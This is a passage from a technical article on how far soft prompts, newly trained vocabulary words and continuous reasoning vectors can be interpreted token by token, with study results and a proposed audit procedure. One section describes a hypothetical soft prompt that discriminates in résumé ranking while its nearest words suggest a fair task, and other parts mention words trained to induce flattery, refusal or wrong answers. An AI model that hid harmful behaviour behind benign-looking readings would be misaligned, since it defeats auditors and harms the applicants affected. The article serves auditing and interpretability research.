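The "Be concise." prompt for Gemma 3 4B, whose nearest words included "London", always came before the user's message. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* also trained another four soft tokens for the same instruction. These filled the blank in a short written phrase that varied from step to step: "Be ___.", "Act ___.", "Please ___.", "You should ___." or just "___." Both prompts imitated the instruction well, with the one before the message closing 97% of the gap and the one inside the phrase closing 99%.

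The model's own descriptions of the two prompts differed much more. For the prompt in front, it gave answers such as "Rewrite." One answer contained the word "concise", but in a muddled sentence about summarising the initial instruction. For the framed prompt, every answer was right, and one was exactly "Be concise."

A second pair of prompts made the model reply in Spanish. With the soft prompt in front, the model wrote its descriptions in Spanish too, so it was following the instruction instead of explaining it. With the framed prompt, it answered in English: "Please respond in Spanish." According to the project, this is because a soft prompt in front affects everything the model writes, including the description, while a frame gives the prompt a grammatical role that the model can already handle.

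The words "concise" and "Spanish" must have come from the soft tokens, because the frame could not have supplied them. But the frame did supply "Be", and a model given "Be ___." will predict a style or a manner in the blank. The experiment also introduced frames and variety at the same time, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The source is one researcher's project page, which covers three target behaviours and doesn't report repeated training runs.

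It also provides little evidence about single tokens. The four vectors always filled the blank together, like the words of "as brief as possible", and the model described them as a group. Nobody asked the model about the second vector alone, or swapped one vector between the "concise" and "Spanish" prompts.

### Inside the model

The project also compared the prompts with the written instruction by using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. In its simplest form, it turns a hidden vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, and then turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

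$$z=\max(0,\,Wx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=Vz+c$$

Training adjusts $W$, $V$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k z_k$$

over a huge number of hidden vectors from ordinary text. The first term rewards accurate copies. The second keeps most of the numbers in $z$ at zero, so that each vector has to make do with a few directions. Each position in $z$ is a feature, and researchers label it by reading the passages where its value is highest. Two features in Gemma have the labels "length / brevity" and "Spanish questions".

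At layer 17, the written instruction "Be concise." activated 532 features. The soft prompt in front of the message shared 5 of them, mostly features that respond to anomalies and noise. The framed prompt shared 36, including "length / brevity" and "conciseness / summary". For Spanish, the written instruction activated 210 features. The soft prompt in front of the message shared 10 of them, and the framed prompt shared 27.

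The labels are more informative than the counts. Even the framed prompt shared only 7% of the instruction's features while reproducing nearly all of its effect, so most of those 532 features probably have little to do with being concise. Some of the overlap could also come from the frame, because the instruction contains the word "Be" too. Counting the overlap for an unrelated soft prompt in the same frame would show how much the frame contributes.

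The 5 shared features don't show that the first prompt lacked the concept of brevity. A sparse autoencoder learns from ordinary text and may have no direction for what an unusual vector contains. At layer 17, its reconstruction error for this prompt was about 50 times the error for random ordinary tokens, so it was hardly representing these vectors. The model could still use them, since its answers became concise. With framing, the error fell most of the way back to normal. So framing seems to produce hidden vectors that resemble those of real text, which tools built for real text can analyze. The same content might be present without framing, in a form that those tools miss.

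### The price of readability

Framing didn't make the soft prompt less effective in the "concise" experiment, but it did for a behaviour that never had a written form. The project page describes an experiment in which adding a steering vector, a fixed direction, to Gemma's hidden vectors made it write brooding literary prose. Soft prompts were then trained to imitate the result. The soft prompt placed in front closed 76% of the gap, and the framed one closed 66%. The model described the framed prompt as "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which suits the prose, but also as an instruction to channel the voice of "Iaeb Jagthos", who doesn't exist.

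Patel and colleagues had already reported a trade-off between readability and performance, though they measured it on prompts made of real words. Their measure of readability was perplexity. For a prompt of $p$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_p$, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\log q(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $q$ is the probability that GPT2-XL, a larger model than the one they were prompting, gives to each token after the previous ones. Predictable text has low perplexity. They rewarded RLPrompt for accuracy on film reviews, for low perplexity, or for both. These are the results for prompts of 15 tokens.

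| Reward | Accuracy | Start of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 78% | Platform Offline Remote Student |
| Accuracy and some predictability | 69% | Site Site Site Manager Manager |
| Predictability only | 50% | Options Info Info Info |

The last row isn't evidence of a trade-off, because that reward ignored accuracy and guessing would give 50%. The middle row does show a loss of accuracy, but the prompt still isn't readable, since a prompt can easily be made predictable by repeating a word. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity may be a flawed stand-in for readability. On a second task, rewriting reviews in a different style, the same reward lowered the content score by only about 10% and made individual words more recognisable, but the words still followed no consistent pattern.

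In theory, requiring a soft prompt to be readable can never improve the best achievable training loss, but it doesn't always make it worse. When the target is the model's behaviour under "Be concise.", those two words reproduce it exactly, and anyone can read them. When the target is the effect of a steering vector, there may be no sentence that reproduces it exactly, in which case any readable prompt would have a higher loss. The increase therefore depends on the task, and we can't tell from either study how large it usually is.

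### One new word for one concept

Of all the methods, neologism learning trains a single vector most like a word. It adds one new word to a frozen model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, so the word's whole effect must come from one vector. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught Gemma 3 4B seven such words. Each training example had a question, a request of the form "Give me a ~ answer." with the new word in place of the tilde, and an answer that showed the concept the word was meant to express. The loss favoured this answer over the model's normal one. Each new word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate" or "single".

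They then asked the model what the words meant and tested its replies with what they call plug-in evaluation, which puts the description into the prompt in place of the new word and checks whether it produces the same behaviour. They tested single synonyms and also long descriptions, which Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed from the model's replies to 12 questions. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training answers.

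| Concept | Starting word | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | −6% (detailed) |
| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | 36% (exact) |
| Single sentence | accurate | 98% | 98% | 86% (statement) |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | 2% (solitary) |
| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | 17% (unmatched) |
| Refusal | single | 95% | 76% | 23% (ineffective) |
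| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | 14% (small) |

The new words averaged 92%, so a single vector can represent one concept well enough to control the model. The long descriptions averaged 83%, but the first synonyms averaged only 25%.

Many of the synonyms seem to describe the word the vector started from. For the "like" word, which started as "single", the model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" itself. For the short-answer word, which started as "accurate", it gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". These synonyms reveal almost nothing about what training added, so asking the model can have the same weakness as looking up the nearest word.

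This doesn't always happen. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) added two new words to Mistral 7B and initialized both from "general". For the word that stood for short answers, the model suggested "brief" and "succinct". For the word that stood for child-friendly answers, it suggested "childlike" and "simple", but it also explained this word with the non-words "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily".

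A synonym can also work even if it makes no sense to people. Gemma's output described the single-sentence word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. The etymology is invented, but asking for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortened replies from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another odd synonym from Gemma, "record", had no effect.

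The long descriptions did better, partly because a stronger model, Gemini, wrote them. Gemini could see how Gemma behaved while answering the 12 questions, as well as what it said about the new word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini relied on this behavior to describe the "like" word. A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description. The researchers had trained the wrong-answer word on factually wrong answers, but its description was an instruction to produce random words, misspellings and strings of characters. The description still scored 127% because such replies are very wrong.

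### Using the new words in other sentences

A word with a stable meaning should work in sentences it wasn't trained on. Hewitt and colleagues tested this for five of their concepts. They compared words trained on only the standard request to words trained on 16 different requests, six of which asked for the opposite of the concept. For requests with "not", the score measures how well the model avoided the concept.

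| Test | One training request | Varied training requests |
|---|---|---|
| The standard request | 101% | 94% |
| One new word in several requests | 75% | 96% |
| "Not" with the new word | 76% | 89% |
| Two new words together | 52% | 76% |
| Two new words, one of them with "not" | 80% | 76% |

Training on varied requests lowered scores slightly on the standard request and when "not" applied to one of two new words, but raised them on the other three tests. This is fairly direct evidence that training conditions affect stability, though the varied version also trained for about ten times as many steps. In a third version, with varied requests and a penalty on long embeddings, the score for two words together fell back to 54%.

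Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether two small Qwen models could use a new word as a name for a trait, for example to answer whether a given reply showed it. Words trained only through requests like "Give me a ~ answer." failed as names in 11 of 12 cases. Words trained on questions in which the model had to name, recognise or compare the trait nearly always passed.

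A model can also recognise a concept by its new name without treating that name as a command. In larger models, new words for reckless sports or financial advice let the model recognise such advice at least 93% of the time. But when the word alone was the system prompt, it raised the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by a factor of only about 2 to 5 in Qwen, and not at all in Gemma. A plain English instruction raised them by a factor of more than 50. An ordinary word like "reckless" works both ways, presumably because the model has seen it used both ways. In *Concept Tokens* (2026), a new word trained only on definitions of a concept, such as hallucination, also worked in instructions. The model did more of it when asked to and less when asked not to.

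Results are harder to interpret when new words are combined. When Park and colleagues used their short-answer and child-friendly words together, the short-answer word closed 84.5% of its gap, down from 95.5% alone, and the child-friendly word closed 23.4%, down from 69.2%. The larger drop may reflect a serious failure of separability, or the two requests may conflict, since a simple explanation often takes more words. They don't report how the model handles written instructions for both.

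Hewitt and colleagues made this kind of comparison with three new words trained together, one each for answers that are short, contain many numbers, or are more probable according to Gemini. The share of answers that were short enough fell from 74% with the first word alone to 39% with all three. With five examples in the prompt instead of the new words, it fell further, from 92% to 40%. Much of the loss therefore comes from asking for conflicting things. For numbers, however, the success rate fell from 97% to 47% with the new words but only from 98% to 87% with the examples, so some of the interference seems specific to the learned vectors.

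*Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) trained new words to combine with other skills. Each training example required the new skill, such as an operation on a string of digits, and a varying selection of skills the model already had. These words also worked with skills absent from training and with other new words trained separately. But one skill could take up several soft tokens, so the reusable unit may be the whole group, as with the framed prompts.

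They looked for the same effect in ordinary vocabulary. The word "XOR", which names an operation on two bits, improved several open models' accuracy at that operation more than a written definition did. "XNOR", which is about 15 times rarer in text, didn't help. This fits the idea that a token gains its meaning through use in many contexts, although XNOR might be a harder operation for these models.

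### Tokens that fill a gap

What a soft token learns also depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the soft tokens lay near image patches of the target object when the written query left out the object's name, but not when the query included it. The paper suggests that describing the object was redundant once the query named it, so the tokens came to work more like a general instruction to detect things.

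The evidence for these two roles consists mostly of examples. The study replaced the soft tokens with their nearest patches, but only in prompts that named the object. The average detection score fell to 5.3, below the 8.9 that the model reached with no soft tokens. The study didn't test whether patches of the object could replace the tokens when the prompt leaves out the name. The two roles also belong to different trained vectors, so they don't show that any one vector changes its meaning. Showing that would require moving a token trained without the name into a query that contains it.

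Asking the model about these tokens mostly failed. Without an image and a query, the model treated them as the spaces they had been initialized from. With both, it detected objects instead of explaining the tokens.

The study's arithmetic prompts, whose tokens were all nearest to a musical symbol, gave a clearer result. When the researchers asked about the ten soft tokens alone, the model produced incoherent fragments in Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When the question also included two numbers after the soft tokens, as in training, the model often named the right operation. For an addition prompt followed by 53 and 93, it described the task as "What is the sum of the two numbers: 53 and 93?" A multiplication prompt produced "Multiply 53 by 93." However, the model's descriptions did not closely track its accuracy. With one prompt, it added one-digit numbers with 96% accuracy but usually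 described the task as continuing a sequence.

These prompts fail a strict version of the stable claim, since a model can explain the word "plus" without any numbers after it but couldn't do the same for them. The failure is only partial, because the model still applied the right operation in several questions that training had never used. Its arithmetic was less reliable, and in some of the new phrasings it gave 53 × 93 as 4949 or 4989 instead of 4929. As for the readable claim, a short description of what the ten tokens do clearly exists, but it describes all ten together, and the model could find it only when they appeared in the right context.

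The arithmetic prompts were trained in one format, and the model could describe them only in that format. The "concise" prompt was trained in five frames, and the model could describe it when asked directly. This comparison only suggests that training in several frames helps, because the two experiments also differ in model, task and number of soft tokens. A direct test would be to retrain the arithmetic prompts inside several written frames and then ask the model about them with no numbers present.

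## What follows for methods that interpret one token at a time?

Looking up the words nearest to a soft token is the crudest way to interpret it. Better tools examine one position in a running model. They work reasonably well on ordinary text, where researchers can compare the result with the word at that position. A soft prompt has no visible words to compare with, so the tools depend more heavily on the four claims.

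| Method | Claim it mainly needs | Error if the claim fails | What it can still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary readout | Readable | A fragment passes for the whole meaning | Which words the model favours at that layer |
| Patching one position | Local | One token gets credit for its neighbours' content | What the model has gathered at that position |
| Feature labels | Stable | A label based on ordinary text doesn't fit the soft token | Which features are worth testing |
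| Attribution scores | Separable | Shared roles count twice or not at all | Which tokens affect the output of this particular prompt |

### Hidden vectors as words

The logit lens takes a hidden vector from a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix the model normally applies after its last layer. This ranks the vocabulary tokens as if the model had stopped at that layer. A newer variant, the J-lens, first estimates how a change at that layer would affect the final layer, averaged over many texts.

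Both methods can only output single vocabulary tokens. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B an unfinished sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should represent a black hole before it reaches that answer. At layer 24, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, but "black" could equally begin "black coffee".

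Their own method has the model complete each such fragment into a phrase, then checks which phrase's internal representation best matches the hidden vector. Across five models and 2,400 sentences, the right phrase was among the top ten results 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with a similar lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, this rose to between 80% and 99%, so the hidden vectors evidently matched the phrase much more often than the search found it. The model also had the original sentence in its context while completing the fragments, which a soft prompt run by itself would not provide.

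Even if each token is interpreted correctly, combining the interpretations may not give the meaning of the whole sequence. Gong and colleagues split words such as "airport" into "air" and "port" and tried to identify the original among 500 words. Using the average of the two fragments' vectors, which is the same in either order, they identified the right word 23% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. Using a representation that the model computed from both fragments in order, they identified it at least 98% of the time.

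### One position or several?

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how models reassemble split words. In Llama 2 7B, "po" followed by "or" produced nearly the same late hidden vector as the single token "poor". They copied the output of one early attention layer at the "or" position from this run into a run on "err" followed by "or". Across 6,409 such pairs, the copy moved the second run 53% of the way towards the first run's word. Someone who patched the "or" position and got "poor" would have correctly read the information the model had combined there, but not the meaning of "or" itself.

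An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about hidden vectors that researchers insert into its input. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compares giving the oracle the vectors from a whole text with giving it one vector from the most promising position. The whole text worked better on every test except Taboo, in which a model hints at a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained on only one type of data was 21.6% accurate on Taboo with a single vector, compared with 4.4% with the whole text. On a test about the user's gender, the last ten tokens worked slightly better than the whole text (0.995 against 0.970). Extra positions can evidently reduce accuracy when the information is concentrated in one place.

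Giving an activation oracle vectors from more token positions made it much better at explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports an average score of 1.26 out of 5 with the final token's vector and 2.10 with the last 50. The oracle also invented fewer details as the number of positions grew.

These gains don't show that the positions encode anything jointly, because 50 positions may contain 50 separate clues. With more vectors, the oracle can also reconstruct more of the text and answer from that. Running a soft prompt alone would rule out text reconstruction, but not separate clues. To test for separate clues, one could question the oracle about each position separately and see whether the combined answers are as good as the answer from all positions at once.

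*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes each rule for choosing token positions as an assumption about where the signal is. With ordinary text, researchers can try the last token of a name, or a punctuation mark, where models partly summarise sentiment. A soft prompt has no such recognisable positions, so using all its tokens is the safer default.

### Feature labels and importance scores

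Sparse autoencoders can attach many labels to one position. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) examined the 32 most active features in GPT-2's eighth layer for the word "apples" in "I love apples but hate oranges completely". Their labels included "plural nouns" and "countable nouns". Each label came from the five tokens that activated the feature most strongly, and features without a common theme were labeled "polysemantic".

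Five tokens show what activates a feature most strongly in ordinary text. A soft token may activate the same feature for another reason, especially if the autoencoder reconstructs the soft token's vector as badly as it did for the unframed "Be concise." prompt. A label is still a useful hypothesis, which researchers can test by weakening the feature and checking whether the model's answers change as expected from the label.

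Attribution methods score each token's importance. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (Ghosh, Datta and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the token's hidden vector in BERT's eighth layer. Suppose three soft tokens get equal attention and have the values (1, 5), (1, −5) and (1, 0), where the first coordinate makes the model judge sentiment. Their average is (1, 0), and each token contributes a third of the sentiment signal. If we scored these values by length, the first two tokens would get about 5.1 and the third would get 1, because length includes the second coordinate, which cancels out in the average.

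Scores based on removing or corrupting a token at least measure an effect on the model, but they can miss roles that several tokens share. Busigin and Pinter corrupted the three middle positions in words split into five tokens. Corrupting all three at once did 1.6 times as much damage as the separate corruptions added together, which they attribute to positions compensating for one another. In the AutoPrompt deletions on CB, by contrast, the separate losses added up to far more than the joint loss. Without joint tests (or interaction values, which require them), we can't tell whether a set of scores understates or overstates the tokens' combined effect.

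### New York, San Diego and New Diego

Interpreting tokens separately can miss a dependency between them, even when each interpretation is correct. Diffusion language models, which fill in several blanks at once, show how this happens. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) gives the example of two blanks that could hold "New York" or "San Diego". If both cities are equally likely, the correct prediction is 50% "New" and 50% "San" for the first blank, and 50% "York" and 50% "Diego" for the second. These separate predictions don't show that "New" goes with "York" and "San" with "Diego".

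| | York | Diego |
|---|---|---|
| **New**: true probability | 50% | 0% |
| **New**: from separate predictions | 25% | 25% |
| **San**: true probability | 0% | 50% |
| **San**: from separate predictions | 25% | 25% |

Half of the probability goes to "New Diego" and "San York". Better predictions for the single blanks wouldn't help, because those are already exact but don't show which words go together. Similarly, a researcher could correctly list everything that each of two soft tokens might contribute and still not know what the pair does.

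Kawamura and colleagues' method fills each open blank with a blend of its candidate words' embeddings, so every position has information about the candidates at the other positions. On 70 short test prompts, this reduced a measure of mismatched combinations from 2.20 to 0.25 in one model and from 4.27 to 1.76 in another.

They also found that, in all four models, the predictions for a blended vector were closer to a weighted product of the predictions for each word than to a weighted average. An answer that one of the words makes very unlikely therefore tends to stay unlikely, even if another word favours it. A reading such as "60% New, 40% San" could name the right words and still mislead us about the vector's effect, because it suggests a weighted average.

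### Vectors that models reason with

Some models reason with continuous vectors instead of written words, and researchers have also tried to read these vectors one at a time. Soft thinking, for example, uses probability-weighted mixtures of word embeddings. *The Illusion of Superposition?* replaced some of these vectors in QwQ-32B with the embedding of the most probable word. The hidden vectors barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 to the originals.

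Reading each vector as one word works here, mostly because the vectors are hardly mixtures. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, roughly that of a blend of 96% one word and 4% another. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* imposed a more even blend, with 60% one word and 40% another. The logit lens showed signs of both words in the first two or three layers, after which the heavier word dominated, so the reading depends on the layer.

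A confident reading from a late layer is also weak evidence that a vector has one meaning. When *The Illusion of Superposition?* gave Pythia-1B equal blends of randomly chosen words, the model's predictions still concentrated on a few tokens in the last layers, however many words were blended. This didn't happen in an untrained copy of the model.

Coconut, another method, feeds the model's last hidden vector back in as its next input. Its developers tested it on puzzles with made-up words: if all daxes are wugs and all wugs are blickets, is a dax called Rex a blicket or a gorple? They concluded that the vectors encoded a search through the possible paths, partly because the logit lens showed intermediate steps.

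*The Illusion of Superposition?*, however, found that in a fine-tuned GPT-2 the final answer dominated the readings from the first vector onwards, and removing all the vectors left accuracy at 99.0%. Across four fine-tuned models, removing the vectors lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. An earlier version of the work, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, reports 96.6% accuracy without the vectors. The model seems to get the answer directly from the question and then copy it into the vectors, which are easy to read but barely affect accuracy.

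The vectors did matter in small models trained from scratch, where they represented the correct next step along with some alternatives. Removing them reduced a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Part of this drop may have come from training, which taught these models to name a different step of the path depending on how many vectors came before. Without any vectors, they may have named an early step instead of the answer. Removing all the vectors at once also doesn't show what any single vector contributed.

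### The résumé problem

Khashabi and colleagues describe how a careless reading of a soft prompt could hide harm. In their scenario, a developer sells soft prompts that rank résumés, and one of them discriminates against a minority group, intentionally or not. To reassure customers, the developer shows them the prompt's nearest words, which describe a fair ranking task. The customers test the prompt on a few résumés, none from the affected group, and don't notice the discrimination.

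This case is hypothetical, but the waywardness experiments show that a developer could train a soft prompt so that its nearest words match almost any chosen text. Better token-level tools would make discrimination harder to hide, but not impossible. The discrimination might depend on two tokens together, as in the example where the product of two signs selects the task, and then neither token would look suspicious alone. A description of the whole prompt could also be accurate but omit the discrimination.

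The customers' spot check is weak too. If the group makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample of 50 résumés has a 36% chance of including nobody from it. Submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in one cue, such as a name, a school or a gap in employment, would be better. An auditor still has to think of the right cues. Readings of single tokens could help with this, since a suspicious word is a good reason to test a cue, but harmless readings don't justify skipping the test.

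### Checking a four-token prompt

Suppose a prompt of four soft tokens, A to D, raises a model's accuracy on film reviews from 50% to 90%. The logit lens lists "opinion" and "feeling" at C, and someone proposes that C means "judge whether the writer is pleased". The following tests would check that interpretation.

1. **Random vectors.** Apply the same readout to 100 random vectors as long as C, and to the untrained prompt. Mix the results with the real ones and ask someone who doesn't know which is which to pick out those about sentiment. Ramati and colleagues used untrained prompts as a baseline in a similar way when they counted words that reveal bias.
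2. **Several training runs.** Train four more prompts from different random starts. If the same role turns up at A in one run and at D in another, C's gloss may still be right, but it says nothing about third tokens in general. If no token in the other runs has a similar reading, the one at C is more likely to be a coincidence.
3. **Single and joint patching.** Run C through the model alone and patch its hidden vector into a prompt that asks for a description. Then run all four tokens together and patch only C's position, and finally all four positions. Choose the layers using other prompts with known tasks. An exhaustive search like the one Kongsomjit and colleagues describe, over 1,024 pairs of layers, could find the expected answer by luck. If one pair in a hundred mentioned sentiment whatever the input, the search would produce about ten false hits.
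4. **Single and joint deletion.** Four tokens have only 16 subsets, so test them all, with at least two ways of removing a token. Score the model by which of the two answers it considers more probable. Otherwise C could seem useless just because another token sets the answer format.
5. **Behaviour.** Place C among soft tokens from unrelated prompts, and try product reviews and private messages as well as film reviews. The gloss predicts that the model will judge whether the writer is pleased. Adding a remark about delicious food to a negative film review would help distinguish this from a reaction to any kind of praise.

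The table gives invented results for three prompts that would all look the same from the original readout.

| Test | C is enough, B is not | Either B or C is enough | B and C are both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching C after running it alone | sentiment | sentiment | nonsense |
| Patching C's position after running all four | sentiment | sentiment | sentiment |
| Accuracy without B | 90% | 90% | 52% |
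| Accuracy without C | 52% | 90% | 52% |
| Accuracy without B and C | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Accuracy with only C | 88% | 88% | 51% |
| C among unrelated soft tokens | judges sentiment | judges sentiment | no effect |

Patching C's position after running all four tokens gives the same result for every prompt, because the model can move B's content to that position. Deleting only C hides its role in the second prompt. It also doesn't distinguish the first prompt from the third, where the interpretation fits only B and C together. With 1,000 test reviews, an interaction of up to about five points could be noise if the errors in the four scores are independent.

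The gloss is justified if C produces a sentiment description when run alone, random vectors rarely produce one, and C makes the model judge sentiment among any neighbouring tokens that don't already make it do so. The last test should count most, because it is the only one that checks what the gloss predicts in new settings. If C works only in its own prompt, we have to include that limit in the gloss. Before concluding that, we should put the written word "sentiment" among the same unrelated soft tokens. If the word has no effect either, those tokens may be disrupting the model, and C's failure among them is only weak evidence that C depends on its own prompt.
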